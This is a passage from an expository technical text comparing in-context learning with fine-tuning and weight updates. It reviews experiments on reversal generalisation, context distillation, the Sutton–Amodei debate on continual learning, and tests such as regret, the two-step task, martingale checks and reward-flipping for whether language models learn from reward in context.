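A model also has to apply what it has learned to new situations. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares how well Gemini 1.5 Flash does this when facts are placed in its context window and when it is fine-tuned on the same facts. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data. Here it used ordinary next-token training, without rewards, so the experiments compare learning in context with learning in the weights, but not with reinforcement learning.

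One of their datasets, taken from earlier work, describes fictional celebrities in 3,600 training examples. For some celebrities, the name always comes before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington" followed by "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The test gives the description and asks for the name, with three other celebrities as wrong options. The model was right almost every time with the dataset in its context window, but almost never after fine-tuning on it, although guessing would have scored 25%. The fine-tuned model always chose names that had come after descriptions in its training, regardless of the question.

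Context also beat fine-tuning on other material, but by less. Lampinen and colleagues wrote 100 comparisons between invented things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and asked whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp. On 69 syllogisms, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon", fine-tuning did better than chance and context did much better. Fine-tuning may have succeeded on the easier forms by word association, since a model that has seen "all X are Y" and "all Y are Z" may give "all X are Z" a high probability without following the logic.

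In their largest test, they disguised real facts about 110 categories of animals and objects by replacing the words with nonsense, then spread the facts over 2,200 short documents. Learning in context worked better than fine-tuning overall, even though the model saw only an eighth of the documents in its window. Fine-tuned models did get some reversals right here, probably because related facts supported the same conclusion. For example, knowing that eagles have wings gives a model some evidence that they are birds, even if the training data only contained the statement that birds include eagles. Context hardly helped when the training data contained just one fact about a category.

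Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, got a different result on a different kind of task. They invented formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow strict grammatical rules, and gave between 1 and 1,024 example strings to 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights. They fine-tuned for up to 50 passes through the examples, repeated the examples up to 16 times in the prompt for in-context learning, and compared the two methods at their best settings. They tested whether a model gave new correct strings a higher probability than similar strings with errors.

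Fine-tuning usually did better than in-context learning on new strings from the same language. On strings from other languages, the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only when the new language was close to the one they had learned. Fine-tuned models also performed similarly to one another, whereas in-context learning varied a good deal with the model's size and family, and even with the symbols that made up the language.

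These results are compatible because the tasks differ. A grammar is a pattern spread over hundreds of examples, and repeated small changes to the weights are a good way to learn it. Reversing a fact requires finding one sentence and reasoning from it, which is easier when the sentence is in the context window. The models also differ, and in-context learning improved with size in Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, so results from their small models may understate what larger ones can do. This suggests that a model learning from feedback may benefit more from having a particular correction, such as "this move fails because the bridge is out", in the context window, while a skill that takes hundreds of examples to show may be better learned in the weights.

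How well a model uses its context also depends on its training, which is the outer loop in meta-reinforcement learning. *Contrast Matters* (2026) studied models fine-tuned with worked examples in the prompt, across 32 combinations of models and data. Models trained with randomly chosen examples gained little from relevant ones later. Models trained with examples very similar to the question were more likely to copy an answer from the prompt, and were less accurate when no similar example was available. Mixing similar and dissimilar examples avoided both problems.

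### Moving what a model learns in context into its weights

A model can also use its context to produce better training data. Lampinen and colleagues asked a model to rephrase and reverse the facts in their datasets. They also asked it to write out what followed from those facts, with the other documents in its context. After they added this text to the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned model improved on every kind of test they highlight, and in many cases it did better than the model that had the facts in its context window.

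Context distillation does this without writing out the inferences. It trains a model that lacks some helpful text to behave like a model that has it. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the helpful text can be instructions or lessons from experience. For the puzzle-solver, it could be a failed attempt and an explanation of the mistake:

1. Give the model the puzzle x without the feedback c, and let it write a reply y.
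2. At each token of the reply, compute the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens, first without c and then with it.
3. Change the weights so that the probabilities without c move towards those with c.
4. Repeat over many puzzles, then use the model without the feedback.

The version without the feedback is the student and the version with it is the teacher. Training minimises the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

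D = average of log [π(y | x; θ) / π(y | x, c)] over the student's own replies y.

"On-policy" means the student writes the replies, so it gets corrections in the situations its own mistakes lead to. On the slot machine, a student that has seen nothing chooses A 50% of the time, and a teacher that has seen the win chooses A 66.7% of the time. This gives D = 0.5 log(0.5 / 0.667) + 0.5 log(0.5 / 0.333) = 0.059. Training drives D towards 0, where the student also chooses A 66.7% of the time. A policy-gradient step on the same win moved the learner's probability of choosing A to 51.25%.

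But the next slot machine may have its better lever on the other side, and the student would start with a groundless preference for A. The weights should store whatever remains true of later tasks, such as how much the levers usually differ. *Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation* (2026), which applies the method to image generators, uses a version of the helpful context only if it also improves results on tasks set aside for testing.

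The teacher can be the same model as the student. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) shows the teacher an expert's solution and prompts it to answer in its own way, including its reasoning, so that it doesn't copy the solution word for word. The student then learns from the teacher's probabilities, which give a target for every token instead of one score for the whole attempt. But the teacher can pass on only what it gets from the text in its context window, so if a model ignores its scores, distillation will not teach it to use them.

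Large corrections can also damage what the weights already hold. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) limits the size of each correction in a task where a model chooses the next step on a route. A hint identifies a good step, and the teacher raises that step's probability only until its new distribution reaches a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.1 from the original. In one case, a step's probability rose from 4.9% to 17.2%, and the alternatives kept their odds relative to one another. The teacher's weights also follow the student's slowly. After each update, they are a mix of 95% old teacher weights and 5% new student weights.

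*When Context Returns* (2026) found that distilled models often did worse when the original text was put back in their context, even on questions they already answered correctly without it. A model that has absorbed a set of instructions may therefore do worse when someone includes them again. The proposed remedy also trains the model to give the same answer with the text as without it, and it reduced the harm in 12 of 14 test settings.

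### Can a long context replace new weights?

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks a system has to keep changing its weights as it works. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he told Patel that the world is too big for anyone to teach a system everything in advance. A worker becomes useful by learning about particular clients and colleagues, and in a system that learns continually, he said, this knowledge "just goes into the weights". He also claimed that language models do not change when something unexpected happens. Patel objected that they do change within a context window, as when a model working on a maths problem identifies its approach as wrong and starts again.

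In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the interviewer suggested that assistants already do some in-context learning, and Sutton replied, "Their weights never change." The slot-machine networks of 2016 also learned with fixed weights, though, so his reply is true but doesn't rule out learning. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and now his business partner, was more careful. He accepted that extra context changes a model's state and therefore its predictions, but argued that some learning has to revise what the weights already hold. For example, people who lose their sense of where their limbs are cannot walk at first, but they can relearn over two or three years by watching their feet.

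Patel shares Sutton's conclusion for more practical reasons. In a June 2025 essay, he described writing with a language model whose suggestions became good after about four paragraphs of corrections, but whose understanding of his taste was lost when the session ended. Written summaries can preserve some of that understanding, but he doubts that they preserve enough. He compares the method to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one attempt and giving the next student notes on what went wrong. He argues that no set of notes would let a beginner play Charlie Parker on the first try.

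The analogy works best for skills that are hard to put into words. It is weaker when the record can stay in the context window, because a model can then reread the corrections instead of notes about them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, relied on this point in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, his February 2026 interview with Patel. He described in-context learning as a slightly weaker and shorter-lived form of human learning on the job, and said that a million tokens could amount to days of human learning. His main example was that a new employee might need six months to understand a company's code, but a model can read the code into its context window and start work. Patel replied that software is unusual because so much of what a worker needs to know is already written down in the code.

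They also disagreed about context length. If a million tokens is worth a week of learning, six months would take about 26 million. Patel pointed out that people report worse results as contexts grow very long. Lampinen and colleagues had the same problem with Gemini 1.5 Flash, so they put only an eighth of their largest datasets in the window. Amodei called longer contexts an engineering problem. He said the model has to train on long contexts, and the computers that run it need enough memory to hold the results of processing them. Neither measure guarantees that the model will use its context well.

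Patel also asked why, if models learn so well in context, companies spend so much on training them to use particular programs, a puzzle he had raised in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Amodei answered that the aim is to train on enough different tasks for the ability to generalise, as happened when language models moved from narrow collections of text to the whole web. In meta-learning terms, he was describing the outer loop. His answer and Sutton's argument about a big world both depend on how far a model can adapt to tasks unlike those in its training. Amodei's evidence was that early language models could extend a list of house prices and sizes by doing a rough linear regression, without having seen that list before. This shows that models can adapt to new data, but regression is a common kind of task, so it doesn't show that they can adapt to unfamiliar kinds.

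Sutton and Javed acknowledge that changing the weights during use, one example at a time, can badly damage what a model already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Javed noted that the coding company Cursor avoids this by pooling data from many users before each update, which does little for someone who wants to teach a model something personal. Sutton calls the problem "totally curable". He proposes giving every weight its own learning rate, so that most weights hardly change when a new example arrives, and adding new random units to the network over time. The system has to learn these rates, and Javed thinks this means training a new model from scratch. Learning the rates would also be meta-learning, with an inner loop that changes the weights. Sutton and Javed's company, Oak Lab, has not yet shown that the method works at the scale of a large language model.

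The two sides disagree less than the argument suggests. Amodei said only that existing methods "may just be enough", and that Anthropic was also working on models that keep learning, which he thought had a good chance of succeeding within a year or two. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Patel's June essay, argued that weight-based reinforcement learning could resemble human learning on the job if models became better at judging their own work and learned more from each attempt. He also thought it very plausible that the better route would build on in-context learning.

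## Which observations would count as evidence of reinforcement learning in context?

Sutton and Amodei disagreed about how much a model can learn in its context window. What kind of learning takes place there is a separate question, and a rising score doesn't settle it. If the puzzle-solver's scores go from 4 to 10 over five attempts, at least four explanations fit, and only one of them is reinforcement learning.

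A model's best score so far can rise over repeated attempts just because the model has had more chances. If each attempt has a 20% chance of solving the puzzle, five independent attempts include at least one success 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% of the time. The best score would therefore rise even if someone cleared the context window after every attempt. To rule this out, researchers can plot the score of each attempt instead of the best so far, and compare it with the scores of attempts made from an empty context.

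The model may also be copying earlier attempts, which show what an answer should look like and supply parts to reuse, whatever their scores. Copying can raise scores if the reused parts are good, but it also makes a model repeat its failures.

A third explanation is that the model uses the feedback to identify which familiar task it is facing. Someone who has played Mastermind, the game of guessing a hidden code, needs only a line or two of feedback to recognise the game and apply a known strategy. On this explanation, the feedback matters, but only because it helps the model choose among strategies it learned in training.

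Finally, the model may be learning from reward. Actions that earned reward would then become more likely, even when nothing in training favoured them, and actions that earned little would become less likely. One model can do all of this at once, so an experiment has to measure how much each process contributes.

### Regret

Regret measures how much reward a learner has missed. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, define it over T episodes as

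regret = T × J* − average of (G₁ + … + G_T),

where J* is the best expected return for one episode and G is the return, or total reward, the learner actually earned in each. The average is over repeated runs, to remove the effect of luck.

If the best possible score on the puzzle is 10 and the five attempts average 4, 7, 9, 10 and 10, the regret is 5 × 10 − 40 = 10. It is 6 after the first attempt, 9 after the second and 10 after the third, then stops growing. If a model averages 4 on every attempt, its regret grows by 6 each time and reaches 30. Lin and colleagues treat slowly growing regret as the mark of a strong learner.

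In a bandit task, researchers can reduce the effect of luck further by scoring each pull by the lever's average reward. Wang and colleagues measured regret this way. If two levers give a reward 70% and 40% of the time, each pull of the worse lever adds 0.3 to the regret, even if that pull happens to win.

Regret is most informative over long runs. Lin and colleagues gave their models only three episodes per task, because the full record had to fit in a context window of 32,768 tokens. Three episodes show little about how fast regret grows. Even over a long run, regret doesn't show why a model improved.

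### What each explanation predicts

| Observation | More samples | Copying | Recognising a known task | Learning from reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later attempts beat independent resampling | No | Often | Yes | Yes |
| Flipping, randomising or removing the rewards removes the gains | No | No | Yes, if rewards identify the task | Yes |
| Low-reward actions become rarer | No | No, seeing them makes them more common | Yes, if the known strategy excludes them | Yes |
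| Exploration increases with uncertainty and with the number of attempts left | No | No | Only if the known strategy explores | Yes for a learner that plans ahead |
| Regret grows more and more slowly | No | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
| After a failure, the model changes the step that caused it | No | No | Yes, if it knows how the task works | Yes, given enough attempts |
| The model succeeds when rewards contradict its prior expectations | No | No | Only if training included similar reversals | Yes |
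| An internal reward-error signal causes changes in behaviour | No | No | Not required | Yes for some learning procedures |

Slowly growing regret and better results than independent resampling are both weak evidence, because copying can produce them and recognition should produce them too. Trying different answers is also weak evidence, since random sampling does that. Exploration is stronger evidence if it changes with the number of attempts left, because a pull that reveals the better lever is more useful with 50 pulls to go than with one. But a model that fails this test may still be learning from reward. Thompson sampling learns from reward, yet it explores according to uncertainty and ignores the number of pulls left.

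*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) combines several such observations in a "duck test". It gave language models their earlier attempts with numerical rewards, and argues that the process looked like reinforcement learning and so probably was. It cites as evidence that reward rose, that the model balanced exploration against exploiting what had worked, that performance improved as the context grew, and that performance fell when the context was short or the rewards were missing.

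Copying would also make performance improve with a longer context. The balance between exploring and exploiting is hard to interpret, because in one version of the method the prompt told the model to alternate between trying something new and building on its best answers. In the other, the prompt described both options and let the model choose. The drop in performance without rewards is the most useful item on the list, because we wouldn't expect copying to cause it.

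A more direct test is to change the rewards in the context while keeping the attempts the same. This is hard to do in a normal run, because a false reward can change the model's next attempt, which then becomes part of the context. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, therefore collected five attempts in advance and showed the model the same five with true, flipped, random or missing rewards.

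They also measured how much more likely a model becomes to repeat an attempt after seeing it:

Δ = log π(attempt | context with it) − log π(attempt | context without it).

If the model learns from reward, Δ should be positive for a high-scoring attempt and negative for a low-scoring one. If it copies, Δ should be positive for both. Kwon and colleagues concluded that copying explained most of what they saw.

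A small effect from flipping rewards doesn't always mean that a model can't learn from them. A model that can detect the bug in its own program barely needs the score, and may reasonably ignore a false one. Flipping rewards is a better test when reward is the only source of information, as in a bandit task. Even a large effect isn't conclusive, because false rewards would also mislead a model that only uses them to recognise a familiar task.

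The best way to separate learning from recognition is to use tasks whose rewards contradict the model's expectations. Suppose a grader gives full marks only to sums that are one too high, so that 2 + 2 = 5 scores 10 and 2 + 2 = 4 scores 0. A model that learns from reward should start adding one to its answers, while a model that recognises the task as arithmetic should keep giving correct ones. But a model that has inferred the scoring rule may still give correct answers, so experimenters should also ask it to predict the scores.

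Song and colleagues rely on a contradiction of this kind when they reject recognition as an explanation. They cite Laskin and colleagues' transformer, which still learned on bandits that reversed the usual pattern of good and bad levers. This is good evidence that the transformer hadn't just memorised the best levers. But the new bandits otherwise worked like the old ones, so it could still have been applying a familiar strategy.

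### The two-step task

Psychologists and neuroscientists have long had to infer from choices alone how people and animals learn. The two-step task, one of their standard tools, distinguishes learners that only remember which choices were rewarded from learners that also use their knowledge of where each choice leads.

In the version Wang and colleagues used, the player chooses left or right and arrives in one of two rooms. Left leads to room X 75% of the time and to room Y 25% of the time, and right does the reverse. One room gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The better room changes from one task to the next.

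Suppose a player goes left, lands in room Y by an unlikely route, and wins. A model-free learner, which keeps only a value for each choice, becomes more likely to go left again. A model-based learner works out that Y is probably the better room and that right usually leads there. If both rooms were equally likely to be the better one beforehand, the probability for Y is now 0.9. A visit to Y is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 on average and a visit to X is worth 0.18, so

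right: 0.75 × 0.82 + 0.25 × 0.18 = 0.66

left: 0.25 × 0.82 + 0.75 × 0.18 = 0.34.

The two learners therefore react differently to unlikely routes:

| Last play | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual route, win | Repeats the choice | Repeats the choice |
| Unlikely route, win | Repeats the choice | Switches |
| Usual route, loss | Switches | Switches |
| Unlikely route, loss | Switches | Repeats the choice |

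Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent network with a model-free algorithm, but with its weights frozen, the network showed the model-based pattern. Without the reward in its input, it performed at chance, which rules out resampling and copying.

The pattern doesn't rule out recognition, however. The routes were the same in every task, so the network only had to work out which of the two rooms was better. It didn't need to plan, either, because the outer loop could have stored a simple rule that produces the same choices, such as "after a win in Y, go right". Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the pattern has other interpretations. A harder version would change the routes from task to task, so that the network had to discover them.

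In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) gave the two-step task and six other psychology experiments to 35 language models. The models read each task as text and named their choices, and the result of each choice went into the prompt for the next. The commercial models that could solve the two-step task were at least as model-based as people, and GPT-4 was significantly more so. Models with more weights behaved in a more model-based way. Behaviour was also more model-based when the prompt asked the model to step back and think about the general problem first, so the result describes a model with a particular prompt rather than the model alone.

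These models, which date from 2023 or earlier, raise a bigger worry than Wang and colleagues' network that the model may simply recognize the task. Researchers have written about the two-step task since 2011, so a language model may well have been trained on descriptions of how a good player behaves. CogBench generates its experiments by program, so a model is unlikely to have seen the exact sequence before, but the task's structure is the same. A disguised version with unfamiliar rules would better test whether the model learned from its own rewards.

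### Changing pay-out rates

When pay-out rates change, a good learner should give more weight to recent results. The usual way to measure this weight is to fit the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which updates the estimated value V of a lever after each reward r:

V ← V + α(r − V).

The difference r − V is the reward prediction error, and α is the learning rate. If V is 0.5 and the lever gives a reward of 1, a learning rate of 0.1 raises V to 0.55 and a rate of 0.5 raises it to 0.75. A high rate is better when a lever's rewards change often, but a low rate is better when they are stable because it averages out noise over more pulls.

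Wang and colleagues' network gave more weight to recent results in runs where the pay-out rates changed quickly. It also had lower regret than UCB, Thompson sampling and a Rescorla–Wagner learner with the best fixed learning rate (α = 0.5). To measure the change in weighting, Wang and colleagues estimated α from the network's choices in groups of ten runs, where each group had only slow changes or only fast changes. A rule with a separate α for each group explained the choices better than a rule with one fixed α.

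They applied the same analysis to a simulated learner with a fixed learning rate and correctly found no benefit from letting the rate vary, so the fitting method probably didn't produce the original result. The Rescorla–Wagner rule didn't describe the network exactly, though, because the fit improved when they allowed for occasional choices unrelated to the estimated values.

An adjustable learning rate is more specific evidence of reinforcement learning than a rising score, because there is no reason to expect an adjustable rate from resampling or copying. But training included both kinds of run, so the network may have learned to recognise each kind and apply a suitable rate.

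Language models have had a less complete version of this test. In CogBench's changing bandit, the better lever switched every few trials. Of the seven well-known models that Coda-Forno and colleagues compared in detail, most struggled and only GPT-4 and Claude-1 did well. But the task was designed to measure how well a model's stated confidence matched its choices, not whether its learning rate adapted to the pace of change. CogBench estimated learning rates in a separate task with four interleaved bandits. The rates were high, and almost all the models had a strong optimism bias, meaning that they learned more from better-than-expected results than from worse-than-expected ones.

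A more recent study, *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026), also examines how models choose, not just how well they score. Five language models chose batches of experiments in areas such as protein design and chemical synthesis. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the choices to separate a preference for options that look good from a preference for those with uncertain results. They found that the language models tended to avoid uncertain options.

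### Do predictions drift without new evidence?

The martingale property, which the coin example illustrated earlier, gives a statistical test of whether a model learns as a Bayesian would. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, state it as

P(next value = z | data) = P(k-th next value = z | data) for every k.

Suppose a model has seen 50 tosses of a coin and gives heads a probability of 0.6. Researchers let it generate 100 more tosses, adding each to its context, and repeat this many times. Across these runs, heads should come up about 60% of the time at every position, because tosses the model made up contain no new information about the coin. If the average drifts to 70%, the model has changed its prediction without evidence.

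Falck and colleagues checked for this kind of drift. They also checked whether a generated value affects later values equally at every distance, and whether uncertainty shrinks at the right rate. For a Bayesian learner, the spread of the estimates should roughly halve when the amount of data quadruples.

They tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simple artificial data. After seeing 50 coin tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception. Departures were more frequent when the models generated 100 more. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly departed from Bayesian behavior in the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on invented patient records written in words. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than a Bayesian learner's would, while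 Mistral and the large GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

Falck and colleagues rejected the Bayesian account, but they didn't expect a model to follow it perfectly. A model with a 1% chance of deviating at each step has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. They therefore relied mainly on short runs and looked for large violations.

Later papers found smaller or more temporary problems. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its previous answers in view. Its average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Starting with five answers the model had given independently removed much of the drift. *Position* (2025), which studied networks trained on artificial datasets to make Bayesian predictions, similarly found a slight violation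 in the first few steps and stability afterwards.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that the models are not exactly Bayesian and measure how much worse this makes their predictions. For example, reordering the same coin tosses can change a model's prediction. After 256 binary outcomes, the log loss of two Qwen2.5 models was only 0.020 and 0.011 bits per outcome higher than that of ideal Bayesian predictions. (Both figures include a small adjustment that keeps any outcome from getting a probability near zero.) With few examples, the models' predictions were also much closer to the Bayesian answer than to a simple count of past frequencies, which gives an outcome zero probability until it has happened once.

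So the models can be close to Bayesian on simple prediction tasks and still fail an exact test. But the martingale test separates Bayesian from non-Bayesian prediction, not reinforcement learning from rival explanations. Even a model that only copies can pass it. Suppose such a model has seen six heads and four tails, and predicts by picking one of these at random and repeating it. Its probability of heads is 0.6. This rises to 7/11 if the model generates a head and falls to 6/11 if it generates a tail, and the average, 0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11, is still 0.6. This may be part of why Llama 3.1 settled down once its context contained several of its own answers.

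A genuine reinforcement learner can fail. Suppose a learner has an optimism bias like the one in CogBench, with a learning rate of 0.2 after a win and 0.1 after a loss. If its estimate for a lever is 0.5, a win raises it to 0.6 and a loss lowers it to 0.45. The average of these two results is 0.525, so the estimate can be expected to rise even before the learner pulls the lever.

A related test looks at how a model's beliefs change when it thinks further or receives new data. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures whether the model's starting belief predicts the direction of the change, which it shouldn't for a Bayesian. If models that start at 70% tend to move to 80% and models that start at 30% tend to move to 20%, they are becoming more entrenched. Akke and colleagues report that *Martingale Score* found such entrenchment when language models reasoned about forecasts and academic papers.

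When Akke and colleagues' models received real experimental results, they made the opposite error, changing their beliefs more than the new data justified and then partly reversing those changes. This happened with every model tested, whether the prompt included the chemistry or replaced it with meaningless labels. The largest changes came after the first batch of results.

Akke and colleagues first corrected the score, because measurement errors make even a perfect Bayesian appear to overreact. If a model's true belief stays at 0.6 but the first measurement is 0.7, the next will probably be lower, which looks like a reversal. The overreaction remained after the correction. They measured beliefs by having another language model read the reasoning before each choice, which could introduce its own errors. However, these beliefs agreed fairly well with beliefs inferred from the choices themselves,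 with a correlation of 0.76. The models clearly respond to results in their context, which counts against resampling as an explanation. The size of the response doesn't show whether they use the results to find better experiments or mostly to stay close to experiments already in the context.

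## Do models improve over repeated attempts because of the reward?

Song and colleagues (2025) and Kwon and colleagues (2026) both gave language models their earlier attempts and scores in the context window, and the models did better than they did with an empty context. Song and colleagues concluded that the models were doing reinforcement learning. Kwon and colleagues concluded that the models were mostly imitating their own attempts, and that wrong scores worked almost as well as true ones.

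The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Rewards seem to matter most when a model has no other way to tell a good attempt from a bad one, and in the main tests of both studies, the models usually had another way.

### Fifty attempts at the Game of 24

In the Game of 24, a player has to make 24 from four numbers, using each number once and only the four operations of arithmetic. Song and colleagues gave 100 of these puzzles to GPT-4.1 and ran the following loop on each one:

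1. Fill the prompt with all earlier attempts and their rewards, then add the puzzle and an instruction.
2. Alternate the instruction. On one attempt it asks for an answer completely different from all the earlier ones, and on the next it asks for an answer that will earn more reward than they did.
3. Let the model write a solution in short steps.
4. Have GPT-4.1, with a different prompt, grade each step. A step earns 3 if the remaining numbers can surely still make 24, 1 if they probably can, and 0 if they can't.
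5. Add the attempt and its grades to the record and start again, for 50 attempts in all.

The paper compares this loop with three other methods. In Best-of-N, the model makes independent attempts, each from an empty context. In Self-Refine, the model writes comments on its answer and revises it. In Reflexion, the model writes a note after each attempt about what went wrong and keeps the notes. The table gives the share of puzzles each method solved at least once and its best scores out of 100 on ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments.

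| Method | Game of 24 | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 49% | 75 |
| Reflexion | 44% | 74 |
| Self-Refine | 47% | 83 |
| Rewards in context, alternating instructions | 90% | 88 |
| Rewards in context, model chooses the instruction | 84% | 87 |

The 90% figure counts a puzzle as solved if any of the 50 attempts solved it, so it can rise with more attempts even if the model learns nothing. Song and colleagues also plotted the success rate of each attempt separately. Their method also had the highest rate by this measure, though the rate rose and fell as the instructions alternated. Counting the best of all attempts therefore doesn't explain the whole gain.

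Trying more varied answers probably explains some of the improvement. A single step-by-step answer from GPT-4.1 was right 6% of the time. If every puzzle had a 6% chance, 50 independent attempts would solve 1 − 0.94⁵⁰ = 95% of the puzzles. Best-of-N solved only 49%, so GPT-4.1 must have had almost no chance on about half the puzzles, presumably because it kept making similar mistakes. An instruction to try something completely different could help a lot on those puzzles, regardless of the rewards.

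The grades were also unusually informative. One of the paper's example prompts includes a failed attempt to make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13. The model added 9 and 10 to get 19, which earned a 3. It then subtracted 13 to get 6, leaving 4 and 6, which earned another 3. Finally, it added 6 and 4 to get 10, which earned a 0. The grades mark only the last step as wrong, so the grader has already done the credit assignment. The model can succeed by keeping the first two steps and multiplying 6 by 4 instead of adding them.

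However, GPT-4.1 graded its own work, so the rewards added no outside information, only the result of a calculation it could have done while solving the puzzle. That extra calculation helps because checking whether 4 and 6 can make 24 is easier than working out how to make 24 from four numbers. But the improvement is as consistent with the model checking its work as with it learning what its environment rewards.

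Song and colleagues found a similar gain in creative writing. GPT-4.1 had to write four paragraphs, each ending with a given sentence, and it graded its own drafts for coherence from 1 to 10. An automated judge preferred the final stories to Reflexion's best in 59% of comparisons and to Best-of-N's in 94%. The drafts kept improving over 50 further attempts, whereas Self-Refine's levelled off and then got worse.

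### Rewards from outside the model

In ScienceWorld, the game provides the rewards. A player moves between rooms, handles objects, and earns points for each subgoal, such as finding the water it has to boil. Song and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini and put each action, its result and its reward into the context. The loop again did best, though it led Self-Refine by only 5 points on the best-so-far measure. Because the context includes the result of each action, a model could learn the layout of the rooms and which commands work without using the rewards.

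A test on text the model had never seen comes closer to isolating the effect of the reward. Song and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini only the titles of 30 papers that had appeared after its training data ended, and asked it to write each abstract. The reward was ROUGE-recall, roughly the share of the real abstract's words that appear in the model's version. The best of 1,024 independent attempts averaged 0.44, Self-Refine reached 0.45 and Reflexion 0.46. With rewards in the context, the model kept improving over 200 attempts and reached 0.59.

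The model couldn't have memorised these abstracts, and its own drafts didn't show which guesses were right, so this is the best evidence in the paper that the reward itself had an effect. But ROUGE-recall doesn't penalise extra words, so a longer abstract with more technical terms can score higher without being a better guess. If the model learned from its scores to write longer abstracts, that would still be learning from reward, but it would be much simpler than learning the content of an unseen paper. Controlling the length or giving random scores would separate these explanations.

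On competition mathematics, the advantage of rewards in context over written feedback depended on whether the model's long reasoning mode was on. A separate grading model with access to the correct answers gave the rewards. With the reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B solved 33% of problems from the Harvard–MIT tournament using rewards in context, against 23% with Reflexion and 17% with Self-Refine. With it on, rewards in context and Reflexion both reached 60%. On AIME, another competition, Self-Refine did slightly better than rewards in context with the reasoning mode on, at 83% against 80%. All three methods still beat a single attempt. Rewards may add less when a model already checks its own work at length.

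### What happened when Song and colleagues took the rewards away

Song and colleagues tested several reduced versions of the loop on the Game of 24, creative writing and ScienceWorld. One version set every reward to 0. Another showed the model no rewards and always asked it for a different answer. They report that performance fell when the reward was absent, and that the version asking only for different answers did much worse than the full loop. They argue from this that the loop does more than produce many answers and keep the best one.

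However, the reduced version removes both the rewards and the instruction to improve on earlier attempts. A model that always has to write something completely different can't finish a nearly correct solution, such as the one that reached 4 and 6. We would therefore expect it to do worse even if the rewards had never affected its answers.

Setting every reward to 0 avoids that problem if the instructions stay the same, but it marks every attempt as a complete failure, even the good ones, which is different from giving no reward. A cleaner test would keep the instruction to improve and replace the true rewards with random ones. Song and colleagues could have built this test from their version that always asked for improvement, since it did as well as the full loop when given true rewards.

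Some independent evidence suggests that revision needs outside help. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) measured the gain from each of up to five revisions on the MalAlgoQA question set. Models revised their own answers, independent answers from the same model, or answers from a different model. In all three cases, nearly all the gain came from the first revision. Song and colleagues' loop kept improving for far longer, and the difference could be due to its rewards, its demand for variety, or the tasks themselves.

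### The wrong rewards work almost as well

Kwon and colleagues ran a similar loop with the reward interventions that Song and colleagues left out. They used Qwen-3.5-9B, a much smaller model, on 40 tasks each from ScienceWorld and two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Each program's reward was the share of tests it passed. The model made 50 attempts at each programming problem, with up to 10 earlier attempts in the prompt, and played 10 episodes of each ScienceWorld task.

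The model did clearly better with true rewards than with independent attempts. Removing the rewards or replacing them with random ones barely changed the improvement. Flipping them, so that the best programs appeared to be the worst, lowered the programming scores slightly, but they stayed closer to the scores with true rewards than to those from independent attempts. A second model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave a similar result on ScienceWorld.

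The tests could still have missed a moderate effect. On HumanEval+, scores were 3.7 percentage points higher with true rewards than with no rewards, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.6 to +13.0. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that intervals like this one don't rule out a small benefit. They didn't publish a significance test comparing true rewards with flipped rewards, the comparison most likely to show a benefit.

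Flipping the rewards in ScienceWorld lowered performance more clearly when they were four verbal grades, from "failure" to "success", instead of numbers. The verbal grades may have been easier for the model to use than numbers whose scale it had to work out.

Weight-based reinforcement learning can also improve a model when the rewards are random, so such improvement doesn't by itself rule out reinforcement learning. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of the OLMo-2 model on the same replies with the same random rewards. One version gained more than the other on average, and training on random text with no hint of a task brought little improvement. Random rewards can apparently bring out abilities that a model already has. The more important result in Kwon and colleagues' experiment is therefore that true rewards helped little more than random ones.

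### Are only 14 cases in 360 sensitive to reward?

Kwon and colleagues also ran the test described earlier, with the same five attempts under every reward condition. They used six models and 60 programming problems, which gives 360 pairs of a model and a problem. They sorted the pairs by three rules:

- If true rewards gave a lower score than independent attempts, there was no improvement (213 pairs).
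- If true rewards beat independent attempts but failed to beat both random and flipped rewards, the improvement didn't depend on the reward (133 pairs).
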